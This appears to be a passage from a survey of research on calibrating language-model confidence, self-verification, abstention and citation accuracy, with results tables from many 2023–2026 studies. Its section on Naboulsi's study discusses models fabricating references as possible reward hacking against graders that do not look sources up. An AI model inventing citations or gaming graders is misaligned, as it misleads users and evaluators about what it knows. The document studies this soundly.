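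There is clearer evidence that a binary reward leaves overconfidence in place than that it always makes it worse. This is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes the stronger argument that binary rewards inherently cause overconfidence. It also finds that updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict, and proposes DCPO, which optimizes the two separately.

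Any such conflict had little effect in the RLCR experiments, which improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Damani and colleagues also tried separating the two goals by starting with the model trained on a binary reward, then applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence parts of its responses. Accuracy held steady, but ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 elsewhere, worse than when they trained for both goals together. This shows that separating the goals doesn't always help, though the experiment didn't test DCPO itself.

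### Rewards for every tolerance of risk

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* arrives at the same reward from a different starting point. The model had failed to adjust when each question came with a different confidence target, so the researchers had it state its confidence, q, and calculated what would happen for users with different thresholds.

A user with threshold t sees the answer if q is at least t. A right answer is then worth 1 point and a wrong one −1. If q is below t, the response counts as an abstention worth 2t − 1 points, which makes t the correct answer threshold. The training reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

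reward for a right answer = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

reward for a wrong answer = −q + (q − q²) = −q²

In each line, the first term comes from users who see the answer and the term in brackets from those who don't. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, the same as in RLCR. Using RLCR's squared error therefore amounts to assuming that every tolerance of risk is equally common. A developer who expects mostly cautious users could give more weight to high thresholds, and the reward would still be a proper scoring rule as long as every threshold had some weight.

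The researchers also tried giving extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. This produces a reward similar to log loss, but with a cut-off that keeps the penalties finite. The bonus for a right answer is large enough to avoid the problem of deliberate errors.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins:

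| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1% | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| With a binary reward | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | – | – | – |
| With the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On the mathematics problems, the small trained model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5 did, even though it solved far fewer problems. A binary reward again slightly improved calibration instead of damaging it.

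Some of this carried over to factual questions, although the training had included none. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and the calibration error fell by almost half, to 0.46. The researchers describe calibration as a skill that transfers between subjects, and compare the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro's error of 0.45. But an error of 0.46 is still very large. The model was right on about 6% of the questions, so its confidence must have averaged roughly 50%.

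The researchers also got confidence estimates from PPO, the older reinforcement learning method that trains a second model to predict the reward. With a binary reward, this prediction estimates the probability that the answer is right. Its smoothed ECE was 0.06 on BeyondAIME, better than the stated confidence, but 0.67 on SimpleQA, so it transferred less well.

### Confidence in single claims

A single confidence score for a long response doesn't show a reader which part might be wrong. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* also trained models to divide a solution into steps and give each step its own score. An interface could then highlight the doubtful steps rather than delete them, because later steps may depend on them.

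The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so the researchers combined the step scores into one number and applied the same reward to it. One version multiplied the scores together, which can leave each score too high. If a wrong solution has ten steps with 80% confidence each, the product is about 11%, which is reasonable for the whole solution even though no single step looks doubtful. Another version used the lowest score, so at least one step has to score 11% to give the same result. This encourages the model to find the weakest step.

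The researchers used GPT-5 to judge individual steps on BeyondAIME. Training with the product raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74 and lowered the smoothed ECE from 0.46 to 0.31. Training with the lowest score gave better results, with an AUROC of 0.79 and a smoothed ECE of 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower smoothed ECE of 0.13, but mainly because 89% of its steps were right. Its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

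PPO's reward predictions did not help find faulty steps because they dropped when the model detected a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

### A score at the end or a marker along the way

A model could also signal doubt while it is still reasoning, early enough to look something up. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence score at the end of a response with a marker that the model writes wherever its reasoning seems unreliable.

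For the final score, they used the same reward as RLCR. In their first evaluation, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. They then compared the method with simpler ones on five sets of factual questions:

| Method | Exact answers | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
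| Rescaling the scores afterwards | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on confidence scores | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Rescaling improved the average match between confidence and accuracy, but more than half of the wrong answers still had confidence above 50%. Fine-tuning removed most of that overconfidence but also reduced accuracy. Only reinforcement learning did well on all three measures.

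The rewards for the marker depended on the final answer:

| Final answer | Without a marker | With a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without a marker and 3.5p with one. Using a marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when p is below about 57%. A model that uses a marker still gives an answer, unlike one that abstains, so being right always increases its reward. The researchers added a penalty for using the marker more than twice, to discourage overuse.

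After training, markers appeared throughout the responses instead of only near the end. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six datasets. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew more or reasoned better, because it also finished with a properly formatted answer 99.9% of the time, up from 58.9%, and a missing answer can't count as right.

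Guo and colleagues then used each signal to decide when to search for documents and answer again, testing both on 2,500 questions. A system that searched when the final score was low got 41.6% of the questions exactly right and searched on 48% of them. A system that used the marker instead got 40.9% right and searched on 61%. An untrained model got 25.9% right without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from better answers after training rather than better-timed searches, because the comparison changed both the model and the rule for searching.

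Training the final score left the structure of the model's internal activations almost unchanged, while training the marker considerably changed the later layers. Guo and colleagues conclude that training the score teaches the model to make better use of a confidence signal it already had, whereas the marker requires it to build something new. The first conclusion fits the evidence from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's ordinary stated confidence leaves out information the model has.

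### Is the model calibrated, or only the number?

A model could learn to write well-calibrated confidence estimates while its answers remain as erratic as before. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that methods such as RLCR calibrate a "reporting interface" and not the model's underlying uncertainty about the answer.

The evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B after RLCR training. For a fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different confidence scores. When it reached the same answer in separate responses, it often stated different scores. The scores also did not track how many of the sampled responses agreed.

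Damani and colleagues had found more consistency in their model. When they kept the reasoning and answer fixed and sampled the analysis again, most confidence scores varied little. The scores varied more when the model reasoned again from the start. Some of that variation is reasonable, since one line of reasoning may support an answer better than another. It is harder to justify when a model is recalling a fact and only the wording differs.

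Yu and colleagues propose an alternative, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), which calculates confidence from the model's answers instead of asking it for a number. CSR samples 16 answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how concentrated the groups are. Confidence is 100% if all 16 agree and 50% if they split evenly between two answers.

This measure fails when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. A binary reward doesn't prevent this, because every wrong answer scores zero whether or not it matches the others. CSR therefore adds a second reward, equal to the share of the other responses that agree with a right answer or disagree with a wrong one.

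Suppose that four of eight responses give the right answer, three give the same wrong answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. With equal weights on correctness and agreement, the rewards are:

| Response | Correctness | Agreement reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1.43 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 0 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Different wrong answer | 0 | 7/7 = 1 | 1 |

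Training therefore makes the model's answers more consistent when they are right and more varied when they are wrong. Without the correctness reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. RLCR's model collapsed similarly when it was trained on the Brier score alone.

The weight on agreement rose from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so wrong answers to hard questions can get a higher reward than right ones. If one response is right and the other seven give seven different wrong answers, the right one gets 1 point and each wrong one gets 1.2. This may help explain why Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18.8% before training to only 27.0% with CSR, compared with 30.8% with a binary reward.

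Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without supporting text. These are the averages over HotpotQA and three other sets of factual questions, with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Training | Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agreement | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.74 |
| Binary reward | Agreement | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.75 |
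| RLCR | Stated number | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.68 |
| CSR | Agreement | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.80 |

CSR had the best averages for all three models, and its average accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the binary reward's. The improvement also held when the researchers measured agreement in four other ways.

The comparison with RLCR is less direct because CSR's confidence came from 16 sampled answers, while RLCR's was a prediction of whether one particular answer was right. For CSR's AUROC, a question counted as correct if at least half of the 16 answers were right. Even the untrained models had a higher AUROC than RLCR when their confidence came from agreement among sampled answers, so part of CSR's advantage comes from sampling rather than training. Compared with the untrained models, which is a fairer test, CSR still lowered ECE by 35% to 57%.

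Rewarding Doubt, another method that trains stated confidence, nearly matched CSR on Mistral, with an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.80. But the model it trained declined to answer about a third of the HotpotQA questions, and these refusals counted as errors.

A practical drawback of CSR is that each question needs 16 answers and 120 comparisons between pairs of answers. The answers are short, however, so CSR generates no more text in total than RLCR, which writes out its reasoning. Replacing the language model that compared answers with a simple measure of shared words changed average ECE by less than 0.01 but made AUROC worse, particularly where answers were full sentences. The experiments covered only short answers, and it is much harder to decide whether two long explanations or computer programs mean the same thing. For those, it is easier to have the model state its confidence as a number,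 even if that number varies from one response to the next.

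## Does training a model to check its own answers reduce false claims?

A model that checks its own draft relies on the same knowledge that produced the draft, so it may repeat its mistake. If it has learned that Toronto is the capital of Canada, it will probably confirm that error when it checks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection to Chain-of-Verification, an early checking method. The paper describes the problem as most serious in fields such as engineering, which need detailed and current information.

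### Asking a model to review its answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-checking by prompting models to answer a question, then to look for problems in their answer, and then to answer again in light of that review. After two rounds, accuracy was lower for every model on every test. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

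A simple calculation shows why a review is risky for an accurate model. Suppose a model is right on a share a of questions, and a review fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

Correcting every wrong answer GPT-4 gave on GSM8K would have raised its score by 4.5 points, while making one in twenty of its right answers wrong would have lowered it by 4.8. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

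Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that these studies used the reference answers to decide when to stop. The model stopped once its answer was correct, so it never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. When the reference answers were used this way, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5%.

Checking can also be less effective than other uses of the same computing time. In one experiment, copies of ChatGPT that criticized each other's solutions reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

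In all these tests, the model could only keep its answer or replace it. A check can also reduce false claims by removing doubtful ones, even when the model can't find the right answer.

### Chain-of-Verification

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to draft a response, write questions that test the facts in the draft, answer those questions, and then rewrite the response.

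In their example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answers Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list. This partly answers the objection, because a narrower question can draw on knowledge that the model had but didn't use when writing the first list.

Checking can work better when the model cannot see its draft while answering the test questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a false statement that is already in the prompt, so they also tried putting the questions in a separate prompt without the draft. They tested both versions by asking Llama 65B to list people with a given profession and birthplace. Without checking, 17% of the names were right. Checking in the same prompt raised this to 29%, and checking in a separate prompt raised it to 36%.

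The separate check cut the average number of wrong names per list by about three-quarters, from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

### VeriFY: training on records of a check

Training can build such a check into a single response. Because developers can train on questions with known answers, training can also show a model which of its checks gave the right result. All the trained methods below use known answers this way, but after training the model has to check its answers without them.

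Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, call their method VeriFY. It fine-tunes a model on written records of checks, called traces. This is a shortened version of one trace, for a question about who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared:

| Stage | Text | Does the model train on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | Dwight D. Eisenhower | No, because it is wrong |
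| Probing question | Who led the United States in the year Peanuts began? | Yes |
| Answer to the probe | Harry S. Truman | Yes |
| Revised answer | Harry S. Truman | Yes |
| Consistency judgement | The initial and revised answers name different people | Yes |
| Final response | I don't know enough to answer | Yes |

The model abstains even though its second answer was right. VeriFY treats disagreement between the two answers as a sign of uncertainty and never replaces the first with the second, so it removes errors without correcting them.

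To build the traces, Altinisik and colleagues had each model answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the probing questions and judged whether the initial and revised answers agreed. The researchers tried nine kinds of probing question. If the initial answer is that Toronto is Canada's capital, for example, one probing question asks which city is the seat of Canada's government, and another asks which country has Toronto as its capital. Rephrasing the question was the best single kind, but a mixture of four kinds worked better.

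The traces were then checked against reference answers. They were kept for training only if the initial answer was right and the revised answer agreed with it, or if the initial answer was wrong and the revised answer differed. This removed every trace in which the model repeated its mistake, which is the case the objection describes, so the training data contain no examples of how to catch such a mistake.

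When the traces were built, the model answered the probe without seeing its draft. After training, it writes the whole trace in one response, so it can see the draft when it answers the probe, as in the weaker version of Chain-of-Verification.

The last column of the table shows how VeriFY avoids teaching the model its own errors. Wrong answers stay in the trace so that the model learns how to respond to them, but training doesn't reward the model for reproducing them. A stricter version, span masking, also excludes everything before the last wrong answer from what training rewards. Span masking preserved more right answers than training on the full traces in all eight models tested, but it didn't always reduce wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B gave 74.7% right answers and 10.0% wrong answers with span masking, compared with 70.5% and 6.6% without it.

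### How well VeriFY works

Altinisik and colleagues summarize their results as a reduction in hallucination of 9.7% to 53.3%, with a loss of recall of 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall here means the share of questions the model can answer correctly on which it doesn't abstain. Results for individual models and tests vary more widely than these ranges suggest. The table shows two models trained on TriviaQA with span masking:

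| Test | Gemma 3 12B, right | Gemma 3 12B, wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, right | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% |
| NaturalQuestions | 50.1% → 41.3% | 49.8% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 57.7% | 33.2% → 27.0% |
| HotpotQA | 37.6% → 29.0% | 62.1% → 21.7% | 32.2% → 28.1% | 32.4% → 28.9% |
| FreshQA | 44.0% → 35.2% | 56.0% → 24.6% | 37.4% → 34.2% | 44.8% → 38.6% |

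After training, Gemma gave less than half as many wrong answers on every test, including the three it hadn't trained on, but its right answers also fell by almost 9 percentage points on each of those three. Llama benefited much less. On HotpotQA, its right answers fell by 4.1 points and its wrong answers by 3.5, and the answers it gave were right 49% of the time, compared with 50% before training. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B improved on this measure, from 38% to 45%, so the problem doesn't affect the whole model family.

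A comparison with two simpler methods helps to show what the trace adds. Knowledge probing, which resembles R-Tuning, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and abstains if too few agree with the first. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% |
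| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% |

Knowledge probing left the fewest wrong answers but also lost many more right ones. If a right answer adds one point, VeriFY scores higher than knowledge probing unless a wrong answer subtracts more than about 3.4 points. VeriFY was only slightly better than self-consistency here, though it needs one response instead of several. The gap was much larger for Qwen2.5 3B, which was poor at judging whether its sampled answers agreed. It gave 14.8% right answers with self-consistency and 52.2% with VeriFY.

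Traces from one model family didn't work well for another. Gemma 2 9B abstained on only 1.5% of questions after training on traces from Qwen2.5 7B, but on 16.8% after training on traces from the smaller Gemma 2 2B. A model apparently has to learn from errors similar to its own, so developers can't reuse one set of traces for every model.

### CritiCal: checking the confidence score

A model can also check its stated confidence. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer. A model might find a question hard but be fairly sure of its choice after ruling out the other options. Across five models, stated uncertainty was better calibrated on open-ended questions, and stated confidence on multiple-choice ones.

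The researchers then had four models critique and revise their own confidence up to five times. Calibration improved slightly in mathematics but got worse on factual questions. With repeated critiques, Llama became less confident and Qwen became more confident. Repetition seems to have amplified each model's existing tendency. If the critiques had been finding real errors, the direction of the change should have depended mainly on whether the answers were right rather than on the model.

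Training on written critiques worked better. The model being trained answered 2,000 questions and gave a confidence score for each answer. GPT-4o compared the model's reasoning with a reference solution and wrote a critique explaining whether the score was too high or too low. In one example, the model wrongly answered "no" with 50% confidence, and GPT-4o suggested about 20%. The model then learned to write such critiques. A critique includes a reason for changing the score, unlike the numerical reward in RLCR.

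The table shows confidence in the answer before and after this training. ComparisonQA tests single facts, StrategyQA requires combining several facts, and MATH-Perturb contains altered mathematics problems:

| Student | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | ComparisonQA | 69.7% → 70.0% | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
| | StrategyQA | 65.1% → 69.0% | 0.226 → 0.179 | 0.612 → 0.644 |
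| | MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 40.0% | 0.609 → 0.588 | 0.571 → 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.6% | 0.326 → 0.333 | 0.598 → 0.580 |
| | StrategyQA | 58.5% → 66.8% | 0.261 → 0.176 | 0.559 → 0.630 |
| | MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 69.1% | 0.480 → 0.432 | 0.274 → 0.328 |

The improvement was clearest on StrategyQA and almost absent on questions about single facts. Zong and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning in the longer answers, which a critique can examine. An answer that gives only a name or date contains no reasoning to examine, so this kind of critique does little to reduce the most basic form of hallucination.

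They also report that a student surpassed its teacher, but this is true only in a narrow sense. On MATH-Perturb, the DeepSeek student had an ECE of 0.432 after training, compared with 0.526 for its teacher, GPT-4o, but it was already better calibrated than GPT-4o before training. Its AUROC was only 0.328, against 0.683 for GPT-4o, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Given its accuracy, stating 100% confidence every time would have lowered its ECE to about 0.31. On StrategyQA, GPT-4o remained better calibrated than both students, with an ECE of 0.103.

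### Does learning to check also improve answering?

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model on mathematics problems. One rewarded the model for solving a problem. The other had the model judge its own solutions and rewarded it only if its verdict was right. A program checked each solution against the reference answer.

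Both kinds of training used GRPO. For the second, the researchers gave the model equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict. They also dropped problems on which every attempt had failed.

This table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, followed by how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model:

| Model | Solved, trained to answer | Solved, trained to check | Correct verdicts, untrained | Correct verdicts, trained to answer | Correct verdicts, trained to check |
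|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to check answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. At least at the smallest size, the models trained to check also did better than the untrained model. With majority voting, the 1.5B model's accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 52.2% to 55.2% after training to check, and to 54.2% after training to answer.

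Training to answer did little to improve the smallest model's checking and made the 3B model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that better answering doesn't bring better checking, although training to answer improved the 7B model's verdicts almost as much as training to check did. They didn't test larger models, so it is unclear whether the asymmetry persists in them.

The 7B model trained to check also wrote shorter solutions, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. The researchers think it learned to check when something looked wrong instead of adding checks that had no effect on the answer. To test this, they inserted errors into partly written solutions and asked models to continue. The model trained to check reached the right answer more often than either the untrained model or the one trained to answer. At all three model sizes, alternating between the two kinds of training raised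 average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training only to answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, also found that models have to learn to criticize their work usefully. When prompted for critiques, the smaller of two reasoning models never produced an informative one, and the larger did so 8.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 1,730 examples that included critiques by stronger models, which had been told whether each solution was right. The smaller model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from 56.7% to 66.4%. Fine-tuning on the same questions without critiques raised it only to 57.1%.

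Both studies measured accuracy on reasoning problems and gave the models no reward for abstaining. Better checking helped them solve more problems, but the results don't show whether the models would admit failure on the rest.

### REIN: separating accuracy from honesty

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models both to judge their drafts and to abstain. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a reflection on whether the draft is reliable, and then gives a final answer or says "I don't know". Training rewards the model if the reflection judges the draft correctly and penalises it if not. Because the reflection is scored against the draft rather than the final answer, the model keeps this reward when it spots an error and then fixes it.

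A separate reward for abstaining follows the same rule as KARL, with groups of 16 responses. The model is rewarded for abstaining if none of the 16 is right and penalized otherwise. As with KARL, one right response is enough to trigger the penalty, so the reward can discourage the model from abstaining on questions it usually gets wrong.

The models trained on labelled GSM8K problems. The researchers then tested the effect of each reward on Qwen2.5 7B. The error rates in this table follow from the accuracy and abstention figures they report:

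| Rewards | Right | No answer | Wrong | Wrong drafts judged reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 84.6% | 0.2% | 15.2% | 28% |
| With reflection reward | 85.2% | 0% | 14.8% | 19% |
| With abstention reward | 84.3% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 20% |
| With both | 85.0% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% |

The reflection reward made the model's judgements of its drafts more honest but hardly changed how many wrong answers it gave. Nearly all the reduction in wrong answers came from the abstention reward. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point throughout.

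The same pattern appears when the researchers compare drafts with final answers across four tests of mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Of 747 wrong drafts, the model corrected 82, abstained on 210 and still gave a wrong answer on 455. Of 2,454 right drafts, it changed 22 to wrong answers and abstained on 33. Unlike GPT-4's reviews in 2023, these checks corrected more answers than they made wrong, but abstaining removed far more errors than correcting did.

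The model endorsed at most 15% of its wrong drafts on any test, so in most of the 455 cases it didn't judge its draft reliable. In one example, the problem is to solve x² − 4 = 0. In its reflection, the model correctly notes that the draft lists only one of the two roots, but its final answer is still just 2, so someone who saw only that answer would get no warning.

The reward weights may help explain this. A correct reflection earns 2 points, a mistaken one loses 2, and abstaining when another response in the group is right loses 4. Suppose the draft is wrong and the model recognizes this but can't fix it. If it gives the wrong answer anyway, it keeps the 2 points. If it abstains and another response is right, its total is −2, the same as if it had wrongly endorsed the draft and submitted it. Abstaining scores higher only when all 16 responses are wrong.

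Training the model to do three rounds of reflection instead of one reduced the share of wrong drafts that it endorsed from 11% to 6%. But on GSM8K, right answers fell from 85.0% to 77.9%, and wrong answers rose from 8.8% to 10.5%.

Huang, Yu and colleagues also compared REIN with methods that improve accuracy without teaching the model to abstain. For Qwen2.5 7B, a majority vote among 16 responses raised average accuracy on the four tests from 64.9% to 71.7%, but the share of wrong drafts judged reliable rose from 40% to 42%. S²R, which rewards a model for checking and correcting its answers, reached 74.1% accuracy and answered every question, so it was wrong on 25.9%. REIN was right on 71.5% and wrong on 18.9%. If a right answer earns one point, REIN therefore scores higher than S²R only when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.4 points.

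## How are models trained to cite sources that exist and support the claim?

Unlike a model's check of its own draft, a citation points to evidence outside the model, which a reader or a program can look up. But the cited work may not exist, or may not support the claim. A database search can usually settle whether it exists. To check support, someone has to read it and compare it with the claim.

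A model that is given documents to cite can still make claims that those documents don't fully support. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 how and why questions along with passages from the web. In about half of the responses, the cited passages did not fully support what the model wrote.

### Does training teach models to invent references?

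Models can easily invent references when they answer from memory. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi asks whether they do this only because they lack knowledge or also because of reward hacking, scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't look it up, so training might favour answers that merely appear well sourced. This would be a version of the pressure to guess that binary grading creates.

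Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct reference. A model is unlikely to have memorized the reference for an obscure work, and the unanswerable questions have no reference to memorize. If a model invents references only because it lacks the real ones, it should behave similarly on both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that if rewards were responsible, later training would raise fabrication most for the obscure works.

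The study used twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B. Each contributed its base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference training, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
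- a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation
- a request for a long answer that didn't mention sources

This produced 43,200 responses with 40,840 citations. A program looked up the citations in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the program couldn't confirm. A response counted as fabricated if it had at least one fake citation.

For obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The base models' low rate doesn't show that they are careful, because they rarely cite anything. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the final release.

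Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, so the later, reward-based stages can't explain most of it. The main prediction also failed, since fabrication didn't rise significantly faster for obscure works than for well-known ones. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had specified. Adding three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, but the effect still didn't appear, and in the new estimate fabrication rose slightly faster for well-known works.

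The prompt made a much clearer difference. These are the estimated fabrication rates with the question alone and with a request for citations:

| Checkpoints | Stage of training | Question alone | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve | Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Twelve | Later stages | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Fifteen | Base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Fifteen | Later stages | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

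The gap between the two changes (the interaction) was 47.8 points with twelve checkpoints and 41.5 with fifteen. It shrank because of one added base model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt requested citations. The other three base models fabricated less.

A request for citations also tends to produce longer answers, which have more room for fake references, but length doesn't fully explain the effect. The later checkpoints fabricated references in 74% of responses when the prompt asked for citations and in 45% when it asked only for a long answer. The number of citations explains more of the effect. If each citation independently had a 30% chance of being fake, a response with two citations would have a 51% chance of containing at least one fake. When Naboulsi adjusted the fifteen-checkpoint analysis for the number of citations, the odds ratio for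 the interaction fell from 6.75 to 2.28.

Naboulsi then trained a simple grader that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible. It ranked a final model's response above a base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both had the same number of citations. Rewarding models for citing more without checking that the works exist would therefore favour the models that fabricate more.

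The internal activations of one model, the final Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B, also showed some evidence of a usable warning signal. A classifier that read them separated fake citations from real ones with an AUROC of 0.89. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations, so the signal seems specific to this task.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. Only Naboulsi labelled citations to check the automated judge, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. In a sample of 150 citations, the checking process caught 78% of the fakes, and its most common mistake was classifying a real citation as fake. The judge also became more likely to classify citations as fake partway through the study. One test suggested that changes in how thoroughly it checked had affected the results for some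 prompts more than others, but the only clear difference was for the prompt that permitted uncertainty.

The judge never used its category for real works that don't support the claim, so the study measures only citations of nonexistent works. It also tested no closed models.

Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven". Later training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that obeys a request for sources when it can't look any up will invent some, whether or not training rewarded invention. To tell whether the reward or instruction-following is responsible, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

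### Letting software write the reference

A developer can prevent fake references without knowing what causes them. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) argues that the language model shouldn't write the final reference itself. The model interprets a vague request such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", searches DBLP, a database of over 6 million computer science publications, and picks a record. It then passes only the record's key to a program, which copies the full reference from the database into a file, so the model can't alter the text.

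Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague citations and averaged three runs. In one comparison, the model had only web search, and in the other, it could search DBLP but had to write out the references itself.

| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, software writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every main detail correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
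| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search, the model got details wrong by inventing plausible ones. For example, it changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Database access alone eliminated these errors and raised how often the model found the right paper from 51% to 84% of requests. Having software do the export then filled in the missing details. The test also took its correct answers from DBLP, so a mistake in the database would have counted as correct.

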